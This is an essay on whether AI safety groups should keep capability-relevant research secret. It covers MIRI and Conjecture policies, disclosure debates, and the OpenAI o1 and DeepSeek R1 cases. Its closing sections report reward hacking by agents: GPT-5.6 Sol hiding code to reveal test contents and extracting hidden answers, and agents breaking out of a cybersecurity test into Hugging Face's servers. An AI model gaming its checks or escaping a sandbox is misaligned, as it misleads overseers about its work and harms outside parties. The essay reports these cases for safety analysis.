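Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, explained in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The research MIRI had in mind aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense, as mathematicians eventually did with infinity. Its new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models by adjusting their numbers a little at a time. MIRI hoped to find a method that would produce systems people could understand from the start. Soares contrasted this with making current systems more robust, which he thought would still leave them too opaque to control. Most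 reliability techniques are of this second kind, which he was setting aside.

One reason for the rule was that nobody can tell where a basic insight will lead. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so users know how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations safer but not faster, and Soares thought that if MIRI's insights turned out like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. His other example was probability theory, which researchers relied on to develop machine learning that can sort pictures of cats, although the theory cannot do this by itself. An insight of that sort might help people build powerful AI many years later, so Soares thought MIRI should delay publishing it, possibly for a very long time.

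Soares also thought that the prospect of publication made MIRI's researchers worse at their jobs. They shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, which might include most of the deep ones. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. The rule let them explore an idea before worrying about whether it was safe. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from half-formed thoughts.

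Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists, and researchers elsewhere would lose insights they could have used. He still expected it to speed up MIRI's own work considerably.

This reasoning is hard to apply to reliability techniques. A researcher can measure how a technique changes an agent's error rate within days, so they have less need to wait years to find out where it leads. Outsiders can also use the technique immediately, so withholding it loses more benefit than withholding a half-formed theory, and releasing it is also more dangerous.

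### What became of the research

By December 2020, Soares had concluded that the new directions had "largely failed", and MIRI relayed this to its readers. He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. In MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the staff reported less concrete progress than they had expected and said they were scaling the work back. MIRI repeated Soares's verdict in a 2024 strategy update. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, although researchers had written some of it up for the public.

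It's unclear whether secrecy caused the failure. Soares had described the work as blue-sky research, which often fails in public too, and no open group was pursuing the same ideas for comparison. But secrecy makes a failure less useful to others, because as long as the technical details stay private, someone outside MIRI with a similar idea can't look up why MIRI's didn't work.

Secrecy can also keep researchers from learning that an idea was never any good. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, who believed they had found something dangerous. When they finally explained it, the idea had often been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't searched the literature because they saw little point in checking whether an idea was new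 if they didn't intend to pursue it. They hadn't tested it either, because testing would have been capability work. Claiming to have a dangerous secret also raised their standing, and others couldn't challenge the idea because they weren't allowed to hear it.

These are one person's observations, without names or counts. They also apply less to a reliability technique that has been tested on a benchmark, because its inventors know it works there. But the inventors don't know whether it works on other people's models or whether someone has already published it.

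### Conjecture's three classes

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more detailed than MIRI's rule. It puts every project into one of three classes and specifies who can move it to another.

| Class | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another safety organisation | All project members agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
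| Public | Everyone | Nothing |

The coordinator is one person with access to every secret and private project. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order. It was considering Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two other alignment researchers to give the outside approval, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

Conjecture kept secrets even from its own staff because the risk of a leak compounds across people, much as the risk of error compounds across an agent's steps. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. So employees were to share a secret only with those who needed it, and preferably aloud, because written notes spread more easily. To add someone to the group that knew a secret, a member had to ask the project lead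 and then give the others a chance to object. The coordinator settled any dispute and could veto the newcomer even if everyone else agreed.

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret is far easier than opening it up. Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A project should start as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job, but Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

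Conjecture's policy covers only information that could advance AI capabilities, so it does not protect the company from embarrassment. Its five examples of hazards all concern ways to train networks faster. The first three are code, a technique, and a theory that leads to a technique. The other two concern techniques that are already public. An employee must not reveal that Conjecture has used such a technique, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique. This precaution has some basis, since a mere description of ARC Evals' tests was enough to inspire Auto-GPT.

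### Halving an agent's errors under Conjecture's rules

Suppose a team at Conjecture is running a public project on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One of its researchers notices that a small change to training halves an agent's error rate, which could roughly double the length of the tasks the agent can complete.

The policy would apply even though none of its five examples mentions errors, because a change that doubles an agent's range could obviously lead to progress in capabilities. Conjecture also gave its staff advice on nearly this situation. Someone who suspects that an experiment in a public project has capability benefits should speak privately to the project lead or the coordinator, who can split off a secret project to investigate. The advice makes an exception for ideas that help alignment and have only a very small chance of improving capabilities,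 but the exception doesn't apply here because the researcher has already seen the improvement.

The coordinator and the project lead would then list everyone who knows about the discovery, including colleagues who heard about it over lunch, and move the notes and code to a restricted folder. The rules are clear up to this point.

They are less clear about the public project. If the researcher got the idea by finding the part of the model that causes the errors, a paper about that part might reveal the method. The policy treats everything related to a secret as secret, unless the people who know it have agreed in writing on an exception. The lead or the coordinator decides what counts as related. If the team has already blogged about the finding, the lead or the coordinator has little to decide, because Conjecture assumes that public information stays public forever and warns that hiding it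 again may attract more attention.

Conjecture's rules are least helpful when somebody proposes to publish. Every member and the trusted outsiders can vote, but the policy has no criteria for them to apply. They have to decide for themselves, for example, how many prevented accidents would justify doubling the range of everybody's agents, and whether it matters if a competitor will make the same discovery within months. They would have to do the same under case-by-case review, which is Anthropic's practice. Conjecture's rules mainly keep the technique secret while the voters decide.

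MIRI's rule would probably allow the technique to be released sooner, because it requires a specific safety benefit and fewer deleted databases is one. Beren's proposal would allow release immediately. Under it, people should call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no bearing on safety. Every reliability technique has some bearing on safety, so the last condition would rule out withholding any of them, however much it advanced capabilities. That is too permissive, and it would be more sensible to weigh the safety benefit against the help to capabilities.

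### The most optimistic judge decides

Conjecture requires everyone on a project to agree to a release, because a single release ends a secret. ARC Evals considered the same danger, the unilateralist's curse, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analysed.

Suppose that ten groups have each discovered the same technique, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Even after careful thought, each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. If each acts on its own conclusion, the technique stays secret only if all ten get it right, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore 65%, compared with 41% for five groups and 88% for 20.

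Even if none of these ten groups is careless or selfish, and their estimates are accurate on average, the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

A shared rule can largely solve this, even if no group's judgement improves. If the ten groups agree to publish only when at least six of them are in favour, at least six would have to make the same mistake at once for a method to be wrongly published, which happens about once in 7,000 cases.

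The wrong shared rule instead blocks publication too often. Suppose publishing the technique would do more good than harm, and each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If any group can veto publication, they block it 65% of the time. Conjecture's policy gives every project member such a veto. With the same error rate, a team of five would block a good release 41% of the time, before the outsiders had voted. ARC Evals took a similar risk when it let a worried minority delay its report.

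A group can also withhold too much if it guards against the unilateralist's curse when no one else has the secret. Suppose a lab finds a technique that nobody has published. Nine other labs may have found it and decided to wait, which would be a strong reason to wait too. Or the lab may be the only one that has found it, in which case there is no curse and its chance of a mistake is still 10%. The lab can't tell which is true from the lack of publications, so it has to ask around, and that may be hard to do without giving the idea away.

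The example also assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten trust the same flawed benchmark, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote will do little to help.

### Kosoy asks for common guidelines

In *Needed*, Vanessa Kosoy (2020) called on alignment researchers to agree on guidelines for what to publish and what to do with the rest. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to solve this alone, and knew of no organisation that shared its policy with the others. Conjecture published its own policy two years later, partly to start this conversation. Kosoy wanted the guidelines to cover whom to ask for advice and how to test a new algorithm safely. She expected most results to remain public as long as no single group could build safe, human-level AI on its own. If one group came close, it would have more reason for secrecy.

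In the discussion, Kosoy suggested judging a result by how much it contributes to a missing ingredient for powerful AI, how practical it is, and how surprising it is to people in the field. A tested way to halve agents' errors would be very practical, but it might not be very surprising, especially if it combined known methods.

A commenter proposed a simpler test that treats AI development as a race between safety and capabilities. Under this test, a group would publish a result only if the result's ratio of safety to capability is better than the average for all future research. Kosoy replied that this could mislead a group whose work is usually much better than average.

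To see why, suppose that the rest of the world produces 1 unit of safety and 10 units of capability a year, and one careful group adds 5 units of safety and 1 of capability. The group then finds a technique worth 1.1 units of safety and 10 of capability. The technique's ratio of safety to capability is 0.11, higher than the rest of the world's 0.10. But the world and the group together produce 11 units of capability a year, so publishing the technique brings powerful AI about 11 months closer. In those 11 months they would have produced about 5.5 units of safety, five times what the technique provides, so the group should keep it secret. The test gives the right answer if the group compares the technique with all research, including its own, because the combined ratio is 6 to 11, or 0.55, which is higher than the technique's 0.11.

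Another commenter objected to writing the guidelines within the alignment community. The commenter argued that researchers become defensive when outsiders write rules for them, and that a small community would be unwise to decide what to withhold without consulting the wider field of machine learning, which produced much of the work under discussion. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines only for her own research and that of people who shared her assumptions. She thought most of what the wider field did was harmful, and she wanted to withhold things from that field in particular.

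Kosoy can keep her own results private without anyone else's agreement. The objection matters more for a discovery that people outside her community are also likely to make. If six of the ten groups in the earlier example follow a common rule and the other four decide for themselves, there is a 34% chance that one of the four publishes by mistake. The share of outsiders is probably much larger for reliability techniques, because every company that sells agents is looking for such techniques. Guidelines written only by alignment researchers would therefore do little to keep a technique secret for long, though they could stop those researchers from being the first to release it.

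### Leake's case for silence, and the replies

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, later went much further than Kosoy and argued on LessWrong that almost all ideas and results about AI should stay among trusted researchers. Leake reasons that building a safe superintelligence is harder than building one without regard to safety, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the latter, so almost any insight will help them more. Leake cares about which effort succeeds first, so speeding up both does no good if capabilities work speeds up more.

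Leake also rejected some common excuses for publishing, arguing that even a small push in the wrong direction is harmful and that repeating a public idea can do harm by making it better known. Leake was especially worried about work that makes AI helpful or understandable, because a helpful AI also helps people who are building something dangerous. Most reliability research fits this description. Leake was less worried about research on what goals an AI should have than about research on how to make it pursue them.

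Several people replied that Leake overestimated how easily a safety researcher can help capabilities by accident. They argued that good ideas are rare, and that developers ignore most of those they hear because they need evidence that an idea works. This is a good defence of speculating on a forum, but a poor one of publishing a reliability technique with benchmark results, because those results are the evidence developers need.

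Another reply compared the sizes of the two fields. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and they are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by only about 10%. Safety researchers' accidental contributions must speed it up by much less. But if they stopped publishing, their own field might slow down by half. The 50% is only an illustration, but the argument holds for typical research. A single unusual result could still help capabilities enough to outweigh the benefit of publishing. Leake's supporters pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and which, in their view, let OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a popular product. The person who did the calculation doubted that example. A better example of such a result would be a technique that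 halved the errors of every company's agents.

Commenters also worried that people who are afraid to publish will become afraid to think, but MIRI had reported that its researchers thought more freely once they knew their work would stay private. Both effects are plausible. MIRI's researchers had colleagues to talk to, whereas Leake admitted that there was no system for sharing ideas privately and suggested that people keep theirs to themselves until one existed. One reply recommended research groups whose members trust each other, share work internally, and consider the side effects before releasing it more widely in stages.

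Leake later described a more modest aim of getting people to at least consider whether to publish. Leake thought some researchers published by habit and overestimated the good it did. That doesn't imply that almost everything should stay private.

### Whether secrecy can be undone

A common argument for these rules is that a group can always publish later but can never unpublish. The second claim is nearly right. A comment on Kosoy's post gives an example from 1979, when the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The department's case weakened when some of the supposed secrets turned out to have appeared in a students' encyclopedia. Its attempt to suppress the article also led people to conclude that Morland was at least partly right.

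Still, the encyclopedia had been available for years and few people had noticed it. The same commenter noted that many AI papers are public but almost unread, and suggested publishing doubtful results without promoting them. That might work for an obscure theorem, but developers are looking for ways to make agents fail less.

The first half of the argument is weaker, because publishing a secret after a year doesn't undo the delay. Soares conceded that others would have less time to build on a result released late, and might waste effort finding it for themselves. Beren warns that research can stay private until it is no longer relevant. If a technique would prevent 100 accidents a month, and somebody else will publish it in a year anyway, releasing it now prevents 1,200 accidents and releasing it in nine months prevents 300. Conjecture also prefers speech to writing, so if the people who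 know a technique leave, there may be little left to publish.

A secret can also get out without anyone deciding to publish it. Some groups keep secrets for years, so the forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes too far when it claims that a secret is stable only if no one, one person or everyone knows it. But Conjecture's own calculation puts the chance of a leak at 79% when 30 fairly trustworthy people know a secret. A leak can be worse than publication because the technique may reach a competitor or a criminal before it reaches cautious developers who would have used it to prevent accidents.

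Publishing and waiting therefore do differ, but the difference shrinks as the wait gets longer and more people learn the secret. It is a good reason to hold a new technique for a few weeks while a handful of people examine it, but a much weaker reason to keep results private by default with no date for reconsidering each one, as MIRI and Conjecture did.

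## OpenAI publishes one way to cut reasoning errors and hides the next

Unlike MIRI and Conjecture, OpenAI decided one result at a time, and it made opposite decisions less than 16 months apart. In May 2023 it published a method for catching mistakes in a model's reasoning and the data it had collected. In September 2024 it announced o1, a model that reasoned much better than its predecessors, but kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results about four months later, in January 2025, which gives a rough idea of how long such a secret lasts.

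All three projects relied heavily on mathematics problems. One wrong step in such a problem usually makes the answer wrong, just as one wrong step makes an agent fail its task in the pⁿ model.

### A label for every step

A language model can write many solutions to the same problem, and a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compares two ways of training a reward model. In outcome supervision, the training labels mark only whether each solution reached the right answer. Process supervision uses a label for each step, which also shows where a solution went wrong.

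A computer can check final answers, but people had to label the steps. They read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The team mostly gave them wrong solutions that its latest reward model had rated highly, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

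The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60. Nine steps at 99% and one at 20% give 0.18, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise strong solution a low score.

The team tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems held out of training. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, each reward model picked one, and a program checked the answer. The step-level reward model picked a correct solution to 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-based model did clearly worse, and was only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew.

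The team also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which were too new to have been in GPT-4's training data. The step-level model got 72.9% of these right, the outcome-based model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The step-level model therefore made about a quarter fewer errors than the outcome-based model.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models that all learned from the same solutions, using the large reward model instead of human labellers. Process supervision again did better. An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

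### A safety method that also improves performance

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate. It rewards a model for steps that people endorse, and it makes the reasoning easier for people to follow. A model rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted.

Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and companies that compete to offer the most capable model may refuse to accept it. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", because it improved performance. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limited this claim to mathematics and said nobody knew how far it would generalise.

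A negative alignment tax is a good reason to expect companies to adopt a method, but it is itself a capability gain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, one reader objected that the experiments had only improved capabilities and that the link to safety was an analogy.

The objection is sound, and the experiments support the safety claim even less than the objection suggests. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately put off using step-level rewards to train the model that wrote them. They therefore built a better checker, which is useful for safety, but did not show that rewarding each step makes a model reason in ways people would endorse.

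OpenAI released the labels to encourage related research but kept GPT-4 itself private. Other researchers soon built on the idea. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) generated labels automatically to avoid the cost of human labelling. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* applied step-level reward models to the safety problem of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are. It trained a reward model on people's judgements of easy problems, then used it to score solutions to hard ones. Academics could hardly have done such work if OpenAI had kept the method to itself.

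### o1 arrives without its recipe

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 9%. When OpenAI used a learned scoring function to select from 1,000 of o1's answers to each problem, the figure rose to 93%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained only in general terms how o1 was trained. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first failed. Two graphs showed its AIME accuracy rising steadily with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not reveal what it rewarded, which problems it used, or how it kept the training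 stable.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave them a summary written by the model. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Monitoring means reading the reasoning for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating someone. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model can reason freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. It did not want users to see the resulting reasoning, which might be offensive or dangerous.

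This is a reasonable argument for leaving the chain of thought untrained and for keeping it out of a consumer product. It is a weaker reason to hide the chain of thought from outside evaluators, who could help with the monitoring, and no reason to hide the training method. Hiding the chain of thought also hurt developers who paid for o1, because OpenAI charged them for reasoning they could not read, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

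Keeping the training method secret was also bad for safety. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, responded safely to 93% of a difficult set of harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited this partly to teaching the model to reason about its safety rules. Other developers could not give their own models the same protection until they worked out the training method themselves.

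### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's base model V3 and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

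advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and all are properly formatted, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore improves the model on questions it gets right some of the time. The results of METR's agents similarly varied from run to run on about a third of their tasks.

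Nobody labels the reasoning steps. If checking its work helps the model reach correct answers, answers that include checking earn more reward, and the model checks more often. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Next it collected about 800,000 good answers, mostly solutions to reasoning problems, and trained on those. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless responses. Judging these qualities required learned reward models, which DeepSeek used only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward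 hacking.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% |
| o1, as announced in September 2024 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |

On the 2025 exam, which was newer than R1's training data, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the additional training at $294,000, not counting the base model.

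| | Step-level supervision, 2023 | o1, 2024 | R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Public | Public | Public |
| Training method | Public | General description | Public |
| Training data | Step labels public | Private | Described, but private |
| Raw reasoning | Public in the dataset | A few examples | Visible to every user |
| Model weights | Private | Private | Public |

DeepSeek also submitted its work to the journal *Nature*, so referees could question the company and outside scientists could examine the models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls this rare for an AI company.

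Releasing the weights also created a safety risk, because anyone who downloads them can run R1 without DeepSeek's filtering system. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 86% of the prompts without the filter and 4% with it. DeepSeek could have avoided this risk by publishing only its training method, although a well-funded group could then have used the method to train its own unfiltered model.

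### What the 130 days measure

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. Weaker imitations came sooner. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepSeek released a preview built on a smaller model in November, at most 79 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Chinese company Alibaba also released a reasoning model in 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview, which beat o1-preview on AIME with a score of 50%.

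The 130 days leave out part of the rediscovery time, because OpenAI had its method before it announced o1.

But hiding the recipe probably gained OpenAI less than 130 days. If OpenAI had published it with the announcement in September, DeepSeek would still have needed time to prepare the data and train the models. The main training runs alone took about 12 days. DeepSeek also built R1 on V3, which it released only in December 2024. Even with the recipe, it would have had to use a weaker base model or wait for V3, so the lack of a recipe may not have been what delayed R1.

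DeepSeek may also have been working on such a model already. Its researchers published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. They also report applying their training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. The quoted phrase may mean only that Alibaba released the model before then.

If DeepSeek was already close, it would have finished at about the same time even if OpenAI had said nothing. But if the announcement made DeepSeek change course or speed up, OpenAI could have gained months by staying silent. Either way, OpenAI gained little by announcing the result and hiding only the method.

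### An announcement is a disclosure

The announcement was useful to competitors because it revealed that a model's AIME score could rise from 9% to 74%, that reinforcement learning was responsible, and that more training and longer reasoning kept helping.

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for improving a model's reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If it tries them in random order, it will find the one that works after 5.5 months on average. If an announcement rules out eight of the others, the average falls to 1.5 months, so the laboratory saves four months without learning any details of the method.

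An announcement can also stop a competitor from giving up. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which consistently failed to improve on AIME and started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The training worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. After early results like these, a team can more easily justify paying for a much larger experiment if a competitor has just shown that the idea works. DeepSeek has not said whether o1 influenced its decision to try larger models, so this effect is plausible but not established. The connection between ARC Evals' tests and Auto-GPT is clearer.

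OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 without announcing it, but it could have left out the graphs and the explanation of how o1 learned, with little loss to customers. A safety group that sells nothing can keep a reliability technique entirely secret. If it announces a large improvement but withholds the method, other groups will probably start looking for the method immediately.

### Whether R1 learned from o1's answers

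Another explanation for DeepSeek's speed is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Fortune (2025) reported shortly after R1's release that DeepSeek may have used questions and answers from o1 in this way. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, but the model's answers also proceeded step by step, and they might have been enough for distillation. Fortune added that OpenAI could find distillation difficult to prove.

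According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI models, but says it did not add them deliberately.

DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3's knowledge cutoff. If that is accurate, the web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not from o1, which came out two months later. R1-Zero is also hard to explain by copying, since it had no worked solutions to learn from after pretraining. The experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which also predates o1, provides some further evidence. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score to 22%, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 8%. This shows that the recipe works without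 o1's help, although the result is far below R1-Zero's 78%.

All this evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has not published its training data. Still, others have found the recipe useful. A researcher told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Copying may have contributed to R1 but probably does not explain most of the result.

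DeepSeek's experiments show how valuable o1's raw reasoning would have been to a copier. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, the smaller model reached 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning reached only 47.0%. OpenAI was therefore right that showing the raw reasoning would have given away a competitive advantage. Hiding it made copying harder but could not stop others from rediscovering the method. After January 2025, anyone could get similar reasoning from R1, whose licence allows people to train other models on its output.

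### The published method turned out to matter less

DeepSeek had also tried rewarding each step and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning, and more trouble deciding whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not always good enough, and human labels were too expensive at scale. It also expected a model to exploit any learned reward model. DeepSeek noted that its failures did not prove the approach could never work.

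This is consistent with the 2023 results. DeepSeek agreed that step-level reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them. But it found little benefit in using them to train the model that writes the answers, and the safety argument depended on that use.

Process supervision may still have helped OpenAI build o1. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the 2023 paper, also worked on o1 and appears in Sequoia Capital's interview about it, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The scoring function behind o1's 93% on AIME did a similar job to his reward model, though OpenAI has not explained how that function was trained. But DeepSeek matched o1 without step-level rewards, so they can't have been essential.

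This would have been hard to foresee in 2023. A reviewer applying Conjecture's rules would probably have kept process supervision secret, because it plainly improved a model's results. Outcome supervision would have looked less dangerous, since it had just produced worse results in the comparison. The secrecy would have kept a useful dataset from safety researchers and done little to delay models like R1.

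By September 2024 OpenAI had much better evidence about which method mattered. Process supervision had removed about a quarter of the errors on fresh exam questions, while o1 made 72% fewer errors on AIME than GPT-4o. The tests differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the difference is large. A measured gain on difficult problems is a better guide to a technique's importance than a guess about where a line of research will lead, but researchers can measure that gain only after they have built the thing they are worried about.

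### From mathematics to agents

An AIME problem has one correct numerical answer, and the model can work on it without acting on the world. Agents have to use tools, deal with incomplete information and handle the consequences of their earlier actions.

R1 was much less impressive on work of this kind. It could not use tools such as search engines, and a fixed procedure guided it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and V3 solved 42.0%, so the share of failures fell by about an eighth, compared with two-thirds on AIME. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training, solved 50.8%.

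DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to evaluate. The small gain therefore shows that R1's skill at mathematics did not carry over to software engineering by itself, not that the method fails for agents.

Companies have since trained agents directly on longer tasks, with mixed results. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, METR's 50% time horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested in 2026 were still inconsistent from run to run. These models also differ in size, data and other training, so nobody can attribute the gains or the remaining errors to reinforcement learning alone.

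An agent that is rewarded for results and can edit files may also be able to earn the reward by changing the test that checks its work. Companies have had to find ways to stop such reward hacking.

Step-level rewards have returned in modified form. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines a judgement of each step with a check on whether the solution eventually succeeds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that applies step-level reward models to agents. Researchers often can't tell whether a single action by an agent was correct, so they estimate this from the task's outcome. These reward models can still be exploited, as DeepSeek had warned.

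Competitors may need longer than 130 days to rediscover a training method for agents, because they need realistic tasks with dependable checks and each experiment takes longer than marking an exam answer. But DeepSeek thought suitable training environments for tool use would not be hard to build, and a large company may already have them. A prompt or a change to a harness is much easier to rediscover, as Broadley showed when he rebuilt ARC Evals' agent on a laptop.

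## Publishing fixes for reward hacking, 2025 and 2026

Agents that learn from rewards for results, as R1 did, can exploit flaws in the automatic check that gives the reward. For example, a coding agent may write a program that only prints the answers its tests expect. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere published several studies of this problem, some of which included fixes that any competitor could use.

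### A fix makes an agent both safer and more useful

Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, openly fails 30, and cheats on 30 in ways its user doesn't notice. The user sees 70 successes, but 43% of them are fake. The developer then finds a fix that stops the cheating. The agent now honestly solves ten of the tasks it had cheated on and openly fails the other 20, so the user sees 50 successes, all of them real.

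Eliminating the hidden failures is a safety gain, and solving ten more tasks is a capability gain. A developer can't publish the fix without giving others both. But on a test that can't detect cheating, the agent's score would fall from 70% to 50%, so a company that competes on such a test has a reason not to use the fix, even though its customers would be better off.

Cheating can also do much more damage than producing a useless program. In July 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

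### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had already found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in June, when it tried to measure the model's time horizon. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

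The estimated horizon depends heavily on how one counts these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than two and a half years of progress at the seven-month doubling time METR originally found. METR warned that none of the three estimates is a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Discarding the runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not much more capable than the best existing models.

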